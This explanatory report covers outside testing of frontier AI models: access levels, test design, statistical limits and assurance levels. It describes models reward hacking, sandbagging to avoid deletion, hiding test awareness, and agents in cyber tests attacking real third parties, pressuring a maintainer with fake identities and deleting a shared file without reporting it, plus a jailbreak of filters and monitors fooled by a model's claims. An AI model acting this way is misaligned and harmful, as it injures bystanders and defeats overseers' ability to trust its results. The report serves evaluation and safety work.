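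A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that hired testers without disclosing it would get the same score as one that hired nobody. The yes-or-no scores also don't distinguish brief engagements from long ones. The Future of Life Institute's data are more detailed but have a similar weakness, because much of the information comes from the companies themselves.

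The two studies agree on the companies they have in common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for outside red-teaming, and they were the only four companies in the 2026 index that named testers. None of the other five had signed the White House commitments. The signatories may have felt more pressure to let outsiders test their systems, or they may publish more about what they do.

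### Testing without the developer

Outsiders can also test a public model without asking its developer. METR marks each of its evaluation reports as a partnership or as work with no company involvement. Of the 15 reports it listed by late September 2026, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, all from 2025, covered Chinese models. One was on DeepSeek-V3, one on DeepSeek-R1, and one on both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

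METR could test DeepSeek and Alibaba models because the companies had released the weights of many of them, which anyone with enough computing power can run. The developer cannot limit the scope of such a test or ask for changes to the report. But the test comes too late to influence the release, and testers learn nothing from it about unreleased models or the company's safeguards for its own staff.

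The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, because METR has reported on Chinese models and the American centre has tested foreign ones. The claim is more accurate for the strongest American models before release, when the developer decides who gets access.

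Some Chinese developers have used a domestic testing body. In late 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had evaluated its GLM-4.6 model. Z.ai said CAICT could use a version without harmlessness training or filters, send it unlimited requests, and publish after the release without the company's approval. Z.ai described the subject of the evaluation only as "general safety issues", so it is unclear whether CAICT looked for dangerous abilities. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent test of its next flagship, GLM-5, before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the 2026 survey. There is no public mention of outside tests of their models, but some may have taken place.

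### Too few testers for the pace of releases

The British institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The American centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British institute's.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, counting a government technology loan as well. It estimated that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set simple standards, and $84 million to be properly equipped. The larger sum is roughly what Britain already spends. Transformer points out that money might not be enough, because no law gives the centre its present duties.

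METR had to choose which models to evaluate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly because it gave priority to a longer study of risks at OpenAI. METR published nine model reports in 2025 but only two in the first nine months of 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also ran two broader assessments of the risks inside AI companies during 2026, so the drop in reports does not mean that it did less work, but several important models came out without a METR report.

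The outside testers who do get access have little time. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported two to three weeks. In three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses and measure some abilities, but they usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build special software around the model or repeat a failed test.

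A longer test can delay a release, and releases follow one another quickly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out about two months apart in 2026. If a team spent three weeks on each model and worked for three developers that each released one every two months, each round of testing would take nine weeks, or about the full two months. The team would have no time to improve its methods or re-examine a model after release.

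The slowest and most expensive tests are the easiest to drop. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how much the model helped people with difficult biological tasks, but did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. None of the other eight companies reported such a trial for its flagship model in the 2026 index.

Cheap tests can also make a model seem safer than it is. The British institute warned that cybersecurity tests with a small computing budget may underestimate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails to break into a network after an hour might succeed if it could keep trying for a week. A tester who couldn't afford the longer attempt would underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

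Few people are qualified to do this work, and the developers want to employ them too. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. The profession is also new. California passed a law to create a register of AI evaluators only in September 2026, as Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In the same month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

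## How is a sound test built, and what goes wrong?

A tester with one model and two or three weeks has to decide early what the test is meant to show. The question should be specific enough to measure, such as "Can this model break into a small company's network without human help?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" The tester would need a different test to find out whether the product's filters could stop a criminal from using it that way, even with the same model and network.

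OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outside testers detailed advice on these choices. OpenAI has a stake in how testing is done, because outsiders test its models and a bad result can delay a product. Some of the advice goes against its commercial interest. For example, it asks testers to draw out the strongest performance they can, which makes an alarming result more likely. Other parts suit the company better, such as the request that testers run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and the warning that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate a danger. Much of the evidence comes from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but OpenAI selected and summarised it.

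### Stating the claim

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, which need different set-ups:

| Claim | Set-up | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The best tools, software and budget that a capable user would plausibly have | Taking a weak set-up for a weak model |
| Safeguards: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | The protections as configured, against the strongest attack such a person could mount | Trying only amateur attacks and claiming protection against experts |
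| Comparison: one model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and software chosen in advance | Crediting the model with an improvement in the test equipment |

The playbook does not settle how to test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A few clear successes can show that a model has a capability, but testing a propensity means measuring how often the model behaves in a certain way and in what circumstances. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took one approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, giving four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and looking for attempts to sabotage safety research.

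A tester should also decide beforehand which result would change the conclusion. Developers seldom publish this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. None of the three reports specified a result that would have disproved its conclusions about chemical and biological risks. None gave an example question or fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

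METR's (2026) summary of its test of Claude Mythos 5.2 was more explicit about its claims and evidence. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was less certain of this. It disclosed that it had worked unpaid, with customer-style access and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. These details let readers see how much of the conclusion depends on Anthropic's word.

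### Choosing tasks

If the tasks are too easy, a tester learns only that the model is at least that good. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR would have needed to develop harder tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

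The format of the questions can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o1 and its successor o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published its results before SecureBio made this recommendation.

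Scores also need a useful comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the others. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but it is still more useful for judging risk than knowing that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed earlier models.

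### Harness and budget

An AI agent works through a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and the chance to try again. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important information as a long task goes on. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

The budget, which testers usually count in tokens, also affects the results. When the British institute raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, and OpenAI recommends that testers call such a result a lower bound.

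It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can be misleading. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 1 attempt out of 10, and each attempt costs $50. Someone who can keep trying will pay an average of $500 per break-in (50 ÷ 0.1). If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). The $500 figure would be more useful than the 10% success rate to a bank deciding how much to spend on security.

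To compare models, a tester may have to accept a harness that is not ideal for any of them. METR, for example, uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch of time horizon estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. When METR added tasks and moved to different testing software, it retested models on the new set-up so that nobody would mistake the effects of the new set-up for progress in AI.

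In a safeguard test, the harness is the software that the attacker uses. The British institute's experts built software to strengthen their attack on GPT-5.5 and found a jailbreak that worked across the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. If they had only typed requests into a chat window and failed, they could have concluded that the filters stop casual misuse, but they would have learned little about whether the filters stop experts.

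### Checking the score

A model can get a high score without solving the task by exploiting a fault in the task or the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might find the expected answers in a file that the testers left accessible. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, describes models that search for the grading program during a test and reason about what it will reward.

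METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can inflate a result. The model's successes at first implied a time horizon (the length of tasks it can handle) of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of them by reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded those successes.

Reviewers can miss cheating too. The AI Security Institute built an automated monitor to detect cheating, refined it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. The institute still describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

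Refusals distort scores downward if an automatic scorer counts them as wrong answers. Contamination means that the questions or answers were in the training data, or that the model can find them online during the test, so the score partly measures memory or searching. New, private questions reduce this risk. Some tasks are broken, for example because the answer key is wrong or a file is missing.

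Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 10 of the 60. Of the 40 it failed, it refused 8, and another 5 were impossible. The raw score is 60%. If the cheated tasks count as failures, the score falls to 50%. If the tester also leaves out the refused and impossible tasks, the score is 50 out of 87, or 57%. Each figure is defensible for some purpose, so a report should give the counts behind it.

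Broken tasks can have worse effects than a wrong score. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

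Apollo looked for this behaviour, known as sandbagging, in GPT-5.5. Its researchers led the model to understand that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. The scores alone cannot show whether the model is honest under pressure or answered correctly because it suspected a test.

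Apollo had access to the model's reasoning, which many testers lack, but even this gives an incomplete picture. According to IAPS, the British institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester relying on what the models wrote would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

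The latest models almost routinely consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without being convinced of it, and even being convinced would not prove that it changed its behaviour.

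Anthropic tried to measure something closer to the effect of evaluation awareness. Its investigators used interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from Anthropic's own behavioural tests. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model had made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

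Some evidence suggests that a good score on an alignment test may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of a test, and less common when they added it.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute adapted Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often than they did with the original tool. The institute also took tasks from its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them through the simulation. If models still suspect a test when the task is genuine, the cause must be the simulated environment, so testers know to improve that.

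Bad behaviour remains informative even if the model claims to know it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence and not excuse it because the model wrote that nothing was real.

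### How much a clean result proves

If a tester gives a model 300 independent chances to misbehave and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. A model that failed 1 time in 100 would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of showing no failures in 300 trials.

This is weaker than it may sound, because a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing the same test without a failure (0.999^300). If customers used that model a million times a week, it would fail about 1,000 of those times.

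The trials also have to be independent. Testers often save time by repeating a smaller number of tasks, for example 30 tasks 10 times each. If the model always behaves the same way on a given task, the repeats add no information, so the tester has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, the original bound of 1% rises to about 2%.

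Even a perfect set of 300 trials covers only behaviour under conditions like those of the test. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, as Mythos 5.2 did in the British trials, only 12 would show no sign of suspicion, and 12 clean trials give an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test. But unless other evidence rules that reading out, the tester would need about 7,500 trials (300 ÷ 0.04) to collect 300 with no sign of suspicion and bring the bound back down to 1%.

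Expensive tests rarely reach 300 trials. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that when the British institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, the model broke through the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The 95% range for the true success rate is roughly 26% to 88% on the first network and 7% to 65% on the second. This uncertainty hardly matters for a capability claim, since three successes are enough to show that the model can break through. But ten attempts without a failure would be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

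### The British testing incident

Some tests in 2026 affected people who had no part in them. On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from one of its research systems. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents had taken action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of that model's 43 runs, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

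In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute shut down all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on a watchful person, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

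The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The access let them download tools and work as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the agents' full abilities. Both steps were common practice. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. That mistake only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct instructions.

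The institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported extensive further work on security and monitoring.

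These controls can make a test less realistic. A model without internet access can't do everything a real attacker could, so the test may understate the danger. An obviously artificial network may also make the model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. The institute hopes to keep enough realism by restricting where agents can go online. Because no measurement justifies an attack on a stranger's project, this seems better than open access for the most capable models.

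### Four incidents at one testing partner

Anthropic's incidents began in hacking exercises built by Irregular, a commercial testing firm, in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither company knew about the mistake at the time.

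The consequences were more serious than in the British case. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems during the hour or so it was available. The model then used stolen login details to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real third parties.

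Anthropic found the first three incidents only because it reviewed its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests the same day, and identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to reach the three victims. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

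The review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says it found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The company has since notified all affected parties.

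Anthropic described the responsibility as shared, since either company could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the runs live or read the records more carefully afterwards. But it decided to make the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, because when a developer gives a contractor an unreleased model without filters, only the developer knows roughly what the model can do.

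Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the faulty set-up, and argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the open connection and partly to the models, which pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

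Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its ordinary pre-release tests. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has now added one. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 30% of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave on the real internet.

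Anthropic resumed hacking tests, including those by outside partners, after adding protections. These include a system that immediately blocks a model when it detects the model trying to escape or getting online, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Partners must also meet new requirements before they can run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity filters. Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that examines a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

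Both Anthropic and the British institute asked METR for an independent review. METR also runs its own tests, so it had to check those too. At the end of August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

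## How much can outside testers see?

The conclusions a tester can draw depend on what the company lets them examine. A tester with access only to the public product can prove that a fault exists but has little basis for saying that there are none. Further access removes some of the reasons a test might miss a fault.

### One claim, tested with more and more access

Suppose a company states that its new model has no hidden dangerous abilities in biology. A tester asks the model 100 hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. If the model fails to give a correct answer, it may not know the answer, the safeguards may have stopped it from replying, or it may be underperforming on purpose. (The figures in this example are invented, but the methods are real.)

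The public product answers 20 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and refuses the other 65. The tester can report that the product gives little help to someone who simply asks. But the tester can't tell from the refusals how many of those 65 questions the model could answer, and limits on customer requests may prevent the tester from trying many different wordings.

The company then switches off the filters and supplies a version without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse. This version answers all 100 questions, 45 of them correctly, so the safeguards had blocked 25 correct answers. The new score better indicates what a criminal could obtain if the safeguards failed.

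Next, the tester reads the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. For 5 of the 55 questions it got wrong, the model worked out the right answer and then submitted a different one, which is a sign of sandbagging. The model therefore knew at least 50 answers. But this method catches underperformance only when the model writes it down, and models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

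A tester with access to log-probabilities can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The model might get two questions wrong after giving the right answer a 40% chance on one and a 0.1% chance on the other, which shows that it was much closer to answering the first correctly. A tester using only the public product would have to ask each question many times to discover this.

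The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. After training on correct answers to other questions, the model gets 70 of the original 100 right. If the examples did not contain the missing facts, the model probably already had the knowledge. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends fine-tuning because it gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

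A tester with access to a model's weights can change the model's internal activity directly, which may provoke behaviour that no typed prompt has produced. The tester can also build a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in that activity, such as one associated with lying. If a probe finds signs of the right answer while the model gives a wrong one, the model is probably hiding the right answer. If the probe finds no such signs, the tester learns less, because the information may be stored in a form the probe can't detect.

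Training records can help explain the remaining failures. If the company removed most research on viruses from the training data, it is plausible that the model failed because it lacked the knowledge. If the company left the research in, the tester has a reason to keep looking. The records may also include estimates of how much dangerous material got past the company's filters.

Finally, the tester interviews staff. They may mention something the tester did not know to ask about, such as a second model with stronger biology skills, a worrying test that the company abandoned, or a written rule that nobody follows. The tester still has to trust them to be honest.

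The later steps take time as well as access, and a tester with only one to three weeks would struggle to complete them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A drawback of longer tests is that the company may change the model substantially in the last 20 days before release.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the best-known argument for deeper access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only black-box access and a few documents. Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from better access.

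A central argument against relying on black-box audits, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. A developer or an attacker might have planted a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and an auditor who never types that phrase would see no sign of it. Black-box auditors also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

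White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. An auditor without gradients has to estimate them from many queries or use cruder methods. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones.

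Casper and colleagues also explain how white-box access could support a claim that a model lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can ask it questions and collect examples in which it did not. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also check whether that activity contains information about the user's politics. If no program can find such information, the model has no basis for tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

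"Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how a company built, tested and deployed a system. It saves auditors time because a developer may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor who receives the code does not have to repeat that work.

Another 2024 paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries are easy to repeat and give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, whatever its design. An auditor with only the training data would have to predict how the model behaves. This position is compatible with the view that black-box access is not enough, because the paper defends it only as a minimum.

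Since 2024, several developers have given outsiders access to models' reasoning and to versions without safeguards, both of which the biology example relied on. This helps with one of the complaints, because testers can now study a model separately from its filters. Some companies have also opened internal records, most notably Anthropic in its work with METR. But outsiders still seldom get to study the internals of an unreleased model. Anthropic's own investigators, for instance, studied Mythos 5.2's internal activity.

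Sources also disagree on what the access labels mean. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a form of white-box access, while *Expanding External Access* classes simpler forms of fine-tuning as grey-box. It also classes access to a model's reasoning and to unfiltered versions of the model as black-box, because the tester still sees only the model's output. A list of what the tester received is therefore more useful than the label.

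### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in the table are their judgements as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Problems it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with reasoning and removable filters; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks, interviews about governance | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Achievable, with early pilots done |
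| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, searching for sandbagging | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data, internal safety discussions, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
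| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; several independent teams with full access | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

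An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In the biology example, an AAL-1 auditor could report finding no evidence of dangerous abilities in three weeks of tests. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own biology tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the audited model was the one customers were using. An auditor would need AAL-3 to say with much confidence that the company was not hiding a more dangerous model.

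### Why the lower levels can miss deception

AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but they assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A dishonest company could leave a project off the list it gives them, and they would not know to sample it. An honest company can still learn a lot from a lower-level audit, which may catch mistakes its own staff missed.

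At AAL-3, auditors look for evidence that is harder to hide. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, so they compare the company's computing capacity with its records of use. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they can provide 3 million chip-days of work, but the records account for only 2.7 million. The missing 300,000 chip-days equal 10,000 chips running for the whole month. The auditors can then ask whether chips were idle or broken, or did work that wasn't recorded.

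The comparison fails if the company has falsified the records or has chips the auditors don't know about. An AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company could defeat the audit by tampering with the equipment or colluding with others.

AAL-4 is designed for a company that takes every opportunity to cheat. Several teams check the evidence separately, sharing no tools or suppliers. The hardware has to produce proof of what it is running, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need such checks to trust each other in an agreement on AI safety. Even with these checks, an entirely new method of evasion could succeed.

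Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors below the top levels can still do this.

### What companies want to protect

Giving outside testers access to its systems can embarrass a company, and it also creates security, commercial and legal risks. Someone might steal the model weights. A tester could learn trade secrets about how the company trains its models and, if they also work for a rival, might unintentionally pass some of them on. Training data and logs may contain personal information protected by privacy law. Test records may describe dangerous pathogens or jailbreaks that still work, and a malicious tester could plan an attack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

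A company can protect a model's weights by keeping them on its own servers and running the tester's programs there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access when the tester can run any analysis but can't copy the model. This is difficult to do safely because some combinations of internal measurements might let a tester reconstruct the weights. Researchers have also used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a company objects to a tester's request.

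Trade secrets call for different precautions. Auditors can work on site, read documents in a supervised room, and use monitored computers and accounts that expire. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", who are allowed to see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could similarly divide the material so that no auditor sees all of it, but auditors might then miss a problem that is visible only when one person combines information from several parts.

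Inspectors in other fields manage such risks routinely. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff.

For personal data, a company can use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes information without revealing it to either side. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customers used. Enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and related privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can handle very large models.

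A sealed environment can protect the tester too. If the company could watch the tests, it might train later models to pass them.

Some companies may also want to avoid criticism, and technical protection won't remove that motive. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Staff also have to spend time supervising outside testers. But a company can use an expiring account or a document room right away, so security alone is a weak reason to offer only black-box access.

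### Testing without an invitation

A tester who uses only public access does not need the company's trust. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

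GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had the highest rates, at 62.8% and 50.9%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so a buyer should look up the specific model rather than rely on the developer's name.

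Public access suits this kind of comparison because Gray Swan can give every developer's model the same tasks. But public access can't show why one model cheats less than another. Astra may have learned not to cheat, or it may have suspected more often that it was being tested. Gray Swan doesn't publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data, so readers can't judge whether they are fair. Gray Swan has also worked as an outside tester for OpenAI, whose models did best.

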